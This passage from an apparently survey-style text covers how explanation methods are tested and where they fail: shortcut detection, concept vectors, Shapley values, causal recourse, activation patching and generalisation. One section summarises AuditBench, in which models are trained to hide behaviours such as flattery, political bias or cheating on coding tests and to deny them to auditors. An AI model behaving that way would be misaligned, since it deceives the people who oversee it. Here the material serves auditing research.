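| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
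|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants who saw any of the explanations gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, while those who saw only its predictions gave it 4. The explanations made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and no method led them to reject the model conclusively. With a warning, only the participants who saw concept vectors rejected it. Concept vectors may have helped because they give a suspected signal its own score, whereas people have to judge whether a bright patch on a heatmap matters.

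### When the search succeeds

People are more likely to find a shortcut if they can perceive the signal behind it, inspect inputs that contain that signal, and have some reason to suspect it.

The hospital tag and the snow met the first condition, but the blur did not. A signal can also be audible. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to recordings of happy speech and trained an emotion-recognition model on the recordings. Their explanation method worked much like LIME, silencing random parts of a clip and scoring each tenth of a second. It located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, meaning that a segment with a cough ranked above one without about 92% of the time.

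Bolaños and colleagues conclude that these explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who did not know about it. This is plausible because anyone who plays the highlighted segment will hear a cough. But they measured the score on clips that contained coughs, and no listeners took part. In their published example, the cough also had some importance for a model trained on the original recordings, so false alarms may occur here too.

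The second condition depends on how common the signal is. If a fifth of horse pictures carry a source tag, ten chosen at random have an 89% chance of including at least one tagged picture ($1-0.8^{10}$). If only 1% carry it, the chance is about 10%. An auditor who already suspects the tag can pick out tagged pictures, so suspicion helps with finding the right inputs as well as interpreting the maps.

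Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, found a method that partly makes up for not suspecting a shortcut in advance. The last layer of their image classifier combined 2,048 internal features to score each class. They replaced it with a sparse layer that used 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

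The sparse model was easier to understand. Crowd workers saw visualisations of five of the features the model used for an unnamed class and guessed which of three photographs it would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse model and 36% with the ordinary layer, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Wong and colleagues looked for spurious patterns by showing crowd workers photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. The workers described what the photographs had in common and said whether it belonged to the objects or their surroundings. They noticed, for example, that the model associated chain-link fences with ballplayers and water with snorkels. When Wong and colleagues edited fences and water into other photographs, the model's predictions changed in line with these associations.

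The workers had no list of suspected shortcuts. The method selected photographs that contained the signal and placed them side by side, which made the pattern easier to notice. Since nobody knows all the shortcuts in an ImageNet classifier, the study cannot show how many the workers missed.

Wong and colleagues also examined a toxic-comment classifier whose developers had trained it to stop treating references to identity groups as signs of toxicity. The version with a sparse final layer treated these references as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to comments it had correctly labelled toxic changed the label 74.4% of the time. With the original final layer, the same edit produced a non-toxic label 62.2% of the time. Identity words were an obvious thing to check, but the developers evidently hadn't expected the bias to reverse.

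### Concept vectors can rest on spurious features

Concept vectors were the most useful explanation for the participants who received a warning, but a vector may not represent the concept it is named after. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this on 148 concepts in an image network. For the concept "horse", they trained an ordinary linear classifier, or probe, on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected images without horses that the probe had mistaken for horse images, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without horses.

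The second probe's training data contained no horses, so it could learn only features that tend to accompany or resemble horses. Across the 148 concepts, such probes still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. High accuracy therefore does not show that a concept vector represents the intended concept.

The two kinds of vector also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together, had a similarity of only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The similarity is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because the second probe was trained on images selected by the first, which in itself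 makes their vectors somewhat similar.

A high score for "hospital tag" might therefore reflect something else that tagged X-rays share, such as the scanner. An auditor can address this by pasting the tag onto a random half of otherwise similar X-rays, so that the tag is the only systematic difference. This is harder with a concept such as "horse". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend checking whether a vector locates the concept within the image, and they found that probes that take account of position usually represented the concept better.

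### Auditing language models

Researchers have extended the planted design to language models by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking an auditor to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models covering 14 such behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

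With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools did not examine the model's internals. In one, a second language model wrote many opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This raised success to 58.0%. When the agent had to write the passages itself, success did not improve, and the agent often did not use the tool at all.

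Tools that read or alter the model's activations gave mixed results. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which pushed activations in a direction associated with honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

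Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped the auditing agent find one model's opposition to AI regulation. They showed active features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 when it could only chat with the model. In the model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* for cases where a tool supplies relevant evidence without helping the auditor reach the right hypothesis.

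The auditors in these studies know that there is something to find. So did the human teams in an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), where three of the four teams found a hidden objective. An auditor of an ordinary model does not know whether it has a hidden fault.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had a language model flag anything unexpected. An agent then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B gave the range of a short random-number function as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through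 the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read activations would help another model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict which edits would change a behaviour. The tools were sparse autoencoders and two others that describe activations in words. None made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

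Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones because the training leaves unusual traces. If a model has been trained to keep a word secret, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, which doesn't look unusual. Success on planted behaviours may therefore overstate how well these tools would work on an ordinary model.

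Supporters of such tools reply that the tools are mainly for suggesting hypotheses, whereas this experiment tested the ability to judge hypotheses someone else had proposed. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone, but four cases are too few to settle the matter.

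When a suspected cause is in the prompt, an auditor can test it by editing the prompt, and a full investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars. Explanations of a model's internals would be most valuable when no edit can isolate the cause, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model's unstated suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour. Explanations are also hardest to verify in those cases.

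## Causes in the model and causes in the world

An auditor who edits a prompt and sees the answer change has found a cause of the model's output. People often also want to know whether changing what a feature measures would change the real outcome. "Your resting pulse raised your score" can be read as both claims, but one can be true without the other.

Suppose half of a population exercises. Exercisers have a resting pulse of 60 beats per minute and a 10% risk of heart disease, while everyone else has a pulse of 80 and a 20% risk. Exercise causes both differences, and the pulse itself has no effect on the heart. A developer trains a model on the pulse alone, and it learns the rule

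$$\text{predicted risk (\%)}=\frac{\text{pulse}-40}{2}.$$

The rule is right for everyone in the data. But if a person who does not exercise takes a drug that lowers their pulse to 60, the predicted risk falls from 20% to 10% while the real risk stays at 20%. Both risks would fall if the person took up exercise instead. The model therefore lacks causality as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it, because the change it predicts does not occur in the real system. It still ranks people correctly as long as nobody takes the drug.

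### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

This distinction lies behind a long dispute over how SHAP should fill in missing features. Let $x_S$ be the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the missing features. The two usual choices for the expected output are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The marginal version draws the missing features from the whole population. The conditional version draws them only from people who share the known values.

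Suppose the auditor's data include both pulse and exercise, but the model uses only pulse. For a person who exercises and has a pulse of 60, the model predicts 10%. The average prediction is 15%, so the attributions must add up to −5 percentage points.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prediction, nothing known | 15% | 15% |
| Expected prediction, pulse known | 10% | 10% |
| Expected prediction, exercise known | 15% | 10% |
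| Expected prediction, both known | 10% | 10% |
| Attribution to pulse | −5 | −2.5 |
| Attribution to exercise | 0 | −2.5 |

Exercise gets half the credit under the conditional version because knowing that someone exercises reveals their pulse.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue that the conditional version is wrong. They distinguish a person's real features from the program's inputs. Setting one input doesn't change the others, even if the real features are linked, so they conclude that the missing inputs should be drawn from their marginal distribution. This argument requires no knowledge of causes in the world. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also prefers the marginal version, and attributes the disagreement to the assumptions each version makes in place of missing causal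 information.

Some researchers call marginal values "interventional", which encourages the confusion that Janzing and colleagues wanted to clear up. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) avoids the name because the intervention is on the model's input, not on the real-world quantity it represents.

The case for conditional values is that marginal values can depend on combinations of features that do not occur in the population. If the heart model used exercise as well as pulse, the marginal version would evaluate it on exercisers with a pulse of 80, though the population contains no such people. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing conditional values, argues that a model's output on such combinations has little practical relevance and can make the attributions misleading when features depend strongly on one another. But *Rational Shapley Values*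 (2021) notes that regulators may want to know how a deployed model treats unusual cases, including ones unlike the training data.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. They recommend marginal values, which are "true to the model", for explaining to an applicant why a bank's model refused a loan. They trained a model to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by each type of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, in ranked order, with the population average. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking.

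"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends conditional Shapley values, which are "true to the data", for a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a model that uses few features. Such a model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes.

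The loan result follows almost directly from the method. In a linear model, the marginal attribution to a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score moves when someone sets the feature to the average. The experiment also does not show whether applicants would repay. The gene result is more informative, but Chen and colleagues got the same benefit another way, by fitting a model that shares weight among correlated genes and explaining it with marginal values. This worked about as well and took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

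Being true to the data is also not the same as identifying causes. In the heart example, the conditional version happens to credit exercise, which does lower the risk. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a case where it credits the wrong thing. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for a diabetic and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. Ignoring noise, a reading of 125 fits both a diabetic who ate no carbohydrate and a healthy person with an intake of 100. Given the reading, a large breakfast is therefore evidence against diabetes, and Shapley values computed from the data alone give it a negative attribution. Breakfast is a suppressor here, like the sensor that recorded only electrical noise, and does nothing to prevent diabetes.

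Martin and Haufe's remedy is to treat the other features as set by an intervention instead of merely observed:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)].$$

If someone sets the glucose level directly, the level no longer carries any information about breakfast or diabetes, so the attribution to breakfast becomes zero. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, with no hidden common causes, and it removes only one kind of error. In the heart example, this method would still give the pulse −2.5 points, because it intervenes on the other features but only observes the one it is scoring. Someone deciding whether to take the drug needs to know the effect of intervening on the pulse, which is zero.

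### Advice that changes only the prediction

For a person who does not exercise, a counterfactual explanation of the heart model might be that a pulse of 60 would have given a lower score. This describes the model correctly, but some people would take the drug if they treated it as advice.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish *acceptance*, a favourable prediction, from *improvement*, a favourable change in the real outcome. In their example, a hospital admits visitors only if a model predicts that they do not have Covid. A visitor can take cough drops to suppress the symptoms and get in while still infected. In their view, recourse (advice on how to reverse a decision) should aim at improvement.

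They do not conclude that ordinary counterfactual explanations are useless. Someone contesting a decision needs to know what the model relied on, even if it was a symptom or a pulse, while someone acting on the decision needs to know what affects the outcome. One explanation may not serve both.

Their method looks for the cheapest action $a$ that satisfies

$$P(Y^{\text{post}}=1\mid do(a),x^{\text{pre}})\ge\bar\gamma,$$

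where $x^{\text{pre}}$ describes the person before acting, $Y^{\text{post}}=1$ is a good real outcome afterwards, and $\bar\gamma$ is the required probability. The person who does not exercise has an 80% chance of avoiding heart disease with or without the drug, and a 90% chance after taking up exercise. If $\bar\gamma$ is 85%, only exercise qualifies.

The condition leaves out the model's prediction on purpose. A year earlier, in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), the same researchers had proposed recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome. They later argued that this could rule out an easy and effective action just because the model's prediction would not reflect its effect. They now prefer to redesign the model so that the prediction does reflect it.

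Advice that ignores causes can also stop working once people follow it. Suppose everyone who does not exercise takes the drug. Everyone now has a pulse of 60 and the average risk is 15%, so a model retrained on the new data cannot distinguish the two groups and predicts 15% for everyone. The people on the drug lose half of their apparent reduction in risk, and the exercisers look less healthy than they are.

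Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, analyse this cycle for linear models. With a quadratic cost of acting, the recommended action is

$$a^*=\frac{\kappa}{2}\,C^{-1}G_x w.$$

Here $w$ contains the model's weights, $G_x$ describes how a change in one feature spreads to others, $C$ sets the cost of each change, and $\kappa$ controls how strongly people respond. The goal is a *stable* model, which would not change if it were retrained on the behaviour it has produced. Repeated retraining provably approaches such a model if $\kappa$ is small enough. People still act to raise their score, because the real outcome does not appear in the formula for $a^*$. The retrained weights provide the protection because they reflect how those actions affect real outcomes. On credit data, this approach reduced the incentive to manipulate features that do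 not cause repayment.

König and colleagues point out, however, that changing the model to rely less on features people can manipulate, such as symptoms, may lower its accuracy, because these features are often highly predictive. Both approaches depend on a causal model of the world. A lender that wrongly believes closing old accounts makes people better at repaying will give bad advice with either one.

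### Matched texts that differ in one concept

Claims about causes in the model are easier to test than claims about causes in the world, because anyone who can run the model can do the experiment. The hard part is changing only what the claim is about. A loan model has an input for income, but a model that reads restaurant reviews has no single input for the quality of service.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid crowd workers to rewrite reviews so that one aspect changed and everything else stayed the same. In a simplified example, a reviewer praises the lobster and decor but complains of a rude waiter, and the edit makes the waiter friendly. The benchmark contains 2,299 original reviews and, with the edits, 15,089 texts covering food, service, ambiance and noise. The effect of changing a concept from $c$ to $c'$ is the difference in the model's output,

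$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}=f(x^{c'})-f(x^{c}).$$

If editing a review raises the model's probability of a five-star rating from 0.2 to 0.5, the effect is 0.3, and an explanation that puts it at 0.1 is off by 0.2. Abraham and colleagues tested several explanation methods, including concept vectors. Most could not beat a simple baseline that finds another real review with the desired combination of qualities and uses the model's output for that review.

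*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a successor, replaces the human editors with GPT-4o. The researchers specified causal models for three settings: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical forum posts, and personal statements from job applicants. GPT-4o turned each set of concept values into a text. To make a matched pair, the researchers changed one concept, used the causal model to update the concepts it affects, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and invented author.

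The study scored explanations by their distance from the measured effects (0 is perfect) and by *order-faithfulness*, the share of comparisons in which the explanation correctly ranks two changes by their effect on a class's predicted probability (1 is perfect). The best method averaged a distance of 0.34 and an order-faithfulness of 0.74. Like the CEBaB baseline, it finds an existing text that resembles the original but has the changed concept, and it judges resemblance with a network trained on the task. Asking a language model to write the altered text gave a distance of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49, which is about what guessing would give.

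Earlier research on CEBaB found the opposite: generated texts did better than matched ones. Toker and colleagues suggest that this is because CEBaB rewards imitating human edits, which language models do well. The two benchmarks also measure different causal effects, so an explanation can be accurate about one and wrong about the other. CEBaB measures the effect of changing one attribute while everything else stays constant. In LIBERTy's causal model for job applicants, gender influences education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender may change those too.

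Because Toker and colleagues wrote the causal models themselves, they could also compare causes in the model with causes in the world that produced the data. The table shows how much changing each concept shifted the predicted risk of violence against a nurse, measured as the sum of the absolute changes across the possible answers.

| | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect in the synthetic world | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
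| Qwen-2.5, trained on the data | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o, not trained on the data | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

Gender and age affected Qwen's output about as much as they did the outcomes in the data, but race affected it too much, so training on the data did not fully reproduce the causal effects in it. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o is much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of the training it received after learning to predict text. The figures for gender and age fit this, but race affected GPT-4o more than any of the other four models in this setting.

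### Interventions on activations

Researchers use matched texts to test whether a concept affects a model's output. To test a hypothesis about how it does so, they intervene inside the network. In *activation patching*, they run the model on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a second input, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

Suppose a researcher hypothesises that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, with some activations recording whether to carry a one. If this is right, copying the supposed carry activations from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into 17 + 25, which needs one, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

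Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, turned such experiments into a standard test. One part concerns *circuits*, the subsets of a network's connections that perform a task. The evaluator replaces the activations carried by all other connections and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer survives:

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

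Here $m$ is the strength of the preference, $N$ the whole network, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the network with every component replaced. An $F$ of 1 means the circuit behaves like the whole model. The benchmark averages the gap between $F$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower scores are better. The method that did best overall estimates each connection's effect from gradients. On Llama-3.1 8B, it had a gap of 0.00 on arithmetic and 0.22 on hard science questions, compared with about 0.75 for random circuits.

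Mueller and colleagues tested whether methods find the right connections, as well as match the model's behaviour, by using a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time. Intervening on each connection in turn measures its effect exactly, but this method ranked the true connection higher only 28% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores. The same method had been among the best at reproducing GPT-2's behaviour on one task. They suggest its results were uneven because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when several connections change together.

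The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the carry. The score is the percentage of interventions after which the model gives the predicted answer. The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Learned directions | Individual neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | All activations at that point |
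|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a named city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The first column shows distributed alignment search, which searches for directions in the activations that make the interventions succeed. It leads, as expected, because it is trained on the quantity that the benchmark measures. Sparse autoencoder features, which were meant to improve on raw neurons, did no better than the neurons did. This second comparison is more informative because the same procedure selected both the features and the neurons.

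The weak results for the carry could mean that the model does not add this way, or that it stores the carry in a form these methods cannot find, and the results are not enough to determine which.

### Side effects, inconsistency and rival mechanisms

Lee and colleagues raise three objections to causal claims based on such interventions. An intervention may be non-specific, changing several behaviours besides the one under study. It may be inconsistent, working on some inputs but failing on similar ones. And several features may appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

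A well-designed test can expose an intervention's side effects. For the city task, half of the benchmark's questions ask about the attribute the intervention targets, and the answer should change. The rest ask about another attribute, such as the country when the target is the continent, and the answer should stay the same. Copying all the activations changes every attribute at once, so it scores badly. Intervening on learned directions works better, but about a quarter of these tests still fail in an average layer.

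Inconsistency is harder to address. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark. One team repeatedly resampled the data and discarded connections whose estimated effect switched between positive and negative. Its circuits matched the full models about as closely as any others on most tasks it entered. However, the resulting circuit describes what the model usually does, so it may not explain a particular output. The search for variables also excludes every example the model gets wrong, which are often the ones people want explained.

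An intervention can rule out a rival mechanism only if that mechanism predicts a different result. For example, two models might both add numbers using a carry. The first carries if the final digits add up to at least 10. The second works out the last digit of the answer first and carries if it is smaller than the last digit of the first number, as 2 is smaller than 7 in 17 + 25 = 42. The two rules always agree, and removing the carry changes the answer from 42 to 32 in both models. But if a researcher changes the stored last digit from 2 to 9, the first model answers 49, while the second answers 39 because 9 is not smaller than 7 and it no longer carries.

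Researchers can therefore rule out more hypotheses by choosing interventions for which the remaining ones predict different results, but they can only test hypotheses that someone has thought of. How many experiments they need depends on the claim. The first experiment is enough to establish whether the carry affects the answer, but identifying which algorithm the model uses requires more.

More powerful search methods make this problem worse. In the competition, methods that passed the activations through a non-linear function during training raised the score for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues, citing work by Sutter and others, warn that very flexible methods can find almost any variable, even ones the model does not contain. The search method may then be computing the variable itself. As in the randomisation check for saliency maps, one control is to run the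 same search on a network with random parameters. If the search finds the country there too, its success on the trained model is not evidence that the model uses that variable.

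## Generalisability of models and of explanations

An intervention shows what a component does on the inputs the researcher tried, but people usually want to conclude more. A hospital that sees a convincing explanation of a diagnostic model may expect the model to work on another hospital's patients. It may also expect the explanation to stay true for next year's patients and after the developer retrains the model. And it may expect the same explanation method to work on a different model because a study ranked that method highest. Each expectation needs its own evidence, since a model can fail on new patients while the explanation still describes it correctly.

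### Predicting failure on new data

Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish between models that behave alike on familiar data but differently on other data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations can. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid, using examples that fit two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The string "())(" is valid under the counting rule but invalid under the nesting rule, because its third bracket has no opening bracket left to match. Neither the training data nor the held-out data contained strings on which the rules disagree, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy on the held-out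 data.

Li and colleagues then examined the models' attention heads, the components that set how much weight each part of the input gets. On familiar strings, some heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings.

The heads did not always cause this behaviour. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, models with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule, and models with another type became better. The presence of the second type predicted that a model would apply the rule, even though those heads made the model worse at applying it.

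This is the most direct comparison with held-out accuracy, which by design carried almost no information about the rule. But anyone who knew the two candidate rules could have found the answer by entering "())(". Explanations would be more useful when nobody knows the candidate rules, and the study did not test that case.

Liao and Cao (2026) showed in *The Objective Decides* that a model can store a quantity without using it. They trained a network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the network's activations almost perfectly, but replacing that energy with the value from another state hardly changed the prediction.

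Liao and Cao then examined twelve models on a task with a shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve, yet six failed on shifted data, with about 14% accuracy against 100% for the others. A score based on the overwriting test correlated at 0.97 with accuracy on the shifted data, but with two such different groups, the correlation mostly reflects the difference between them. Liao and Cao also interpret the score inconsistently. A large positive value marks the robust models here, but they advise practitioners to read a large value as a sign that the model stores the quantity without using it.

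*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts which individual answers from a language model will be wrong. In one task, the model judges whether an item costs between two amounts. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 91% when the currency format changed, but those figures do not show which questions it will miss.

Huang and colleagues start from a mechanism proposed in earlier research and find the activations that record an intermediate result, such as whether the price exceeds the lower limit. They copy these activations from the new question into questions that the model has already answered correctly. If the output changes as the mechanism implies, the mechanism is probably still working, and they predict that the new answer is right. The table gives results from five of their ten tests. Each figure is an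 AUC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task and change | Model's confidence (best version) | Probe at the end of the prompt | Copied activations (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits; new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name the recipient in a sentence; new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recall a fact; different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
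| Multiple-choice exam; distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Follow an instruction; longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Copying activations did best in eight of the ten tests, but it needs a known mechanism. On familiar exam questions, where researchers know only part of the mechanism, it did slightly worse than the model's own confidence (0.79 against 0.81). Li et al. and Liao and Cao also knew in advance which rule or quantity to look for. The three studies therefore show that explanations can provide information about failure that held-out accuracy does not, but they do not show that explanations would warn the developer of an ordinary model about an unanticipated failure.

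A simpler idea is to treat unstable explanations as a warning. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) tried this on a model that classifies disturbances in an electricity supply. It measured how much the explanation of each output varied across plausible versions of the model. This variation was worse at flagging recordings from real networks than ordinary uncertainty about the prediction was.

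### Features whose meaning depends on the data

An explanation can be true of the data that produced it and false elsewhere. Take the neuron that Lee and colleagues imagine, in data where all doctors are male and all males are doctors. If it makes translations masculine, there are at least four readings of what it detects:

| Person in the sentence | "Doctor" | "Male" | "Male and a doctor" | "Male or a doctor" |
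|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Female teacher | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Female doctor | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Male teacher | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Active |

The data contain only male doctors and women in other jobs, so all four readings of the neuron fit. Testing a sentence about a female doctor rules out two readings, and testing one about a male teacher shows which of the remaining two is right. The distinction matters because a neuron that detects doctors would be assigning gender by profession, whereas one that detects men would only be reflecting a gender stated in the sentence.

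Real components can also change their behaviour on new inputs. Based on their behaviour on familiar strings, one type of head in Li and colleagues' models should have attended to the properly nested positions in unfamiliar strings, but a quarter of these heads consistently did the opposite. Intervening to even out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A component can therefore look unimportant in an experiment on familiar data even though the model depends on it for other data.

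This problem affects sparse autoencoders in two ways, because both the model and the autoencoder learn from particular data. Lee and colleagues mention a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers found on chat data and that failed on web text. The original experiment, in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), differs slightly from that description. Kissane and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same small chat model, one with web text and the other with conversations, and checked whether the features could reproduce a known direction in the activations that controls refusal.

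The autoencoder trained on web text largely failed. It needed more than 32 features to reproduce the direction better than a single feature from the autoencoder trained on conversations did. The feature that matched the direction most closely seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including words such as "bomb", and removing it was less effective at stopping refusals. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text for the autoencoder to learn a feature for them. They had hoped to train an autoencoder once and reuse it for any task, but concluded that this now seemed much less likely.

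A feature that works well on one kind of text may fail on another. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built classifiers from the features of existing autoencoders and tested eight of these classifiers on data that differed from their training data. They often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the English text but suggested a broader concept than the feature detected.

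The researchers checked whether the classifiers had relied on irrelevant features. Removing features that a language model judged spurious raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.02 and 0.05 in two tasks and lowered it in a third. These changes were much smaller than the drop in AUC caused by the shift, so most of that drop came from the relevant features.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar null result in 2025. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), and tested them on new datasets and different jailbreaks. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect. A classifier built from about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data. Adapting the autoencoder to chat data closed only about half the gap.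 Even a full linear probe did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

Ordinary probes are not always reliable either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for autoencoder features that show whether a model can answer a question. On the original dataset, the best feature was about 80% accurate and a linear probe about 90%. On other datasets, results for both varied widely. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities, where a few features did considerably better. The autoencoder also contained good features for some of the other datasets, but selecting features on the original dataset would not have found them.

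*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) proposes one reason for such failures. In a small artificial example, an autoencoder's training data paired concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. The autoencoder could not reconstruct the new combination. Sparse coding, which works out the active concepts afresh for each input instead of using a trained encoder, reconstructed it correctly.

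Some results are encouraging. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on a model's activations for text alone, but its features also responded appropriately to images. One feature was active both for discussions of security vulnerabilities and for code that contained them. The researchers caution against inferring much from these observations.

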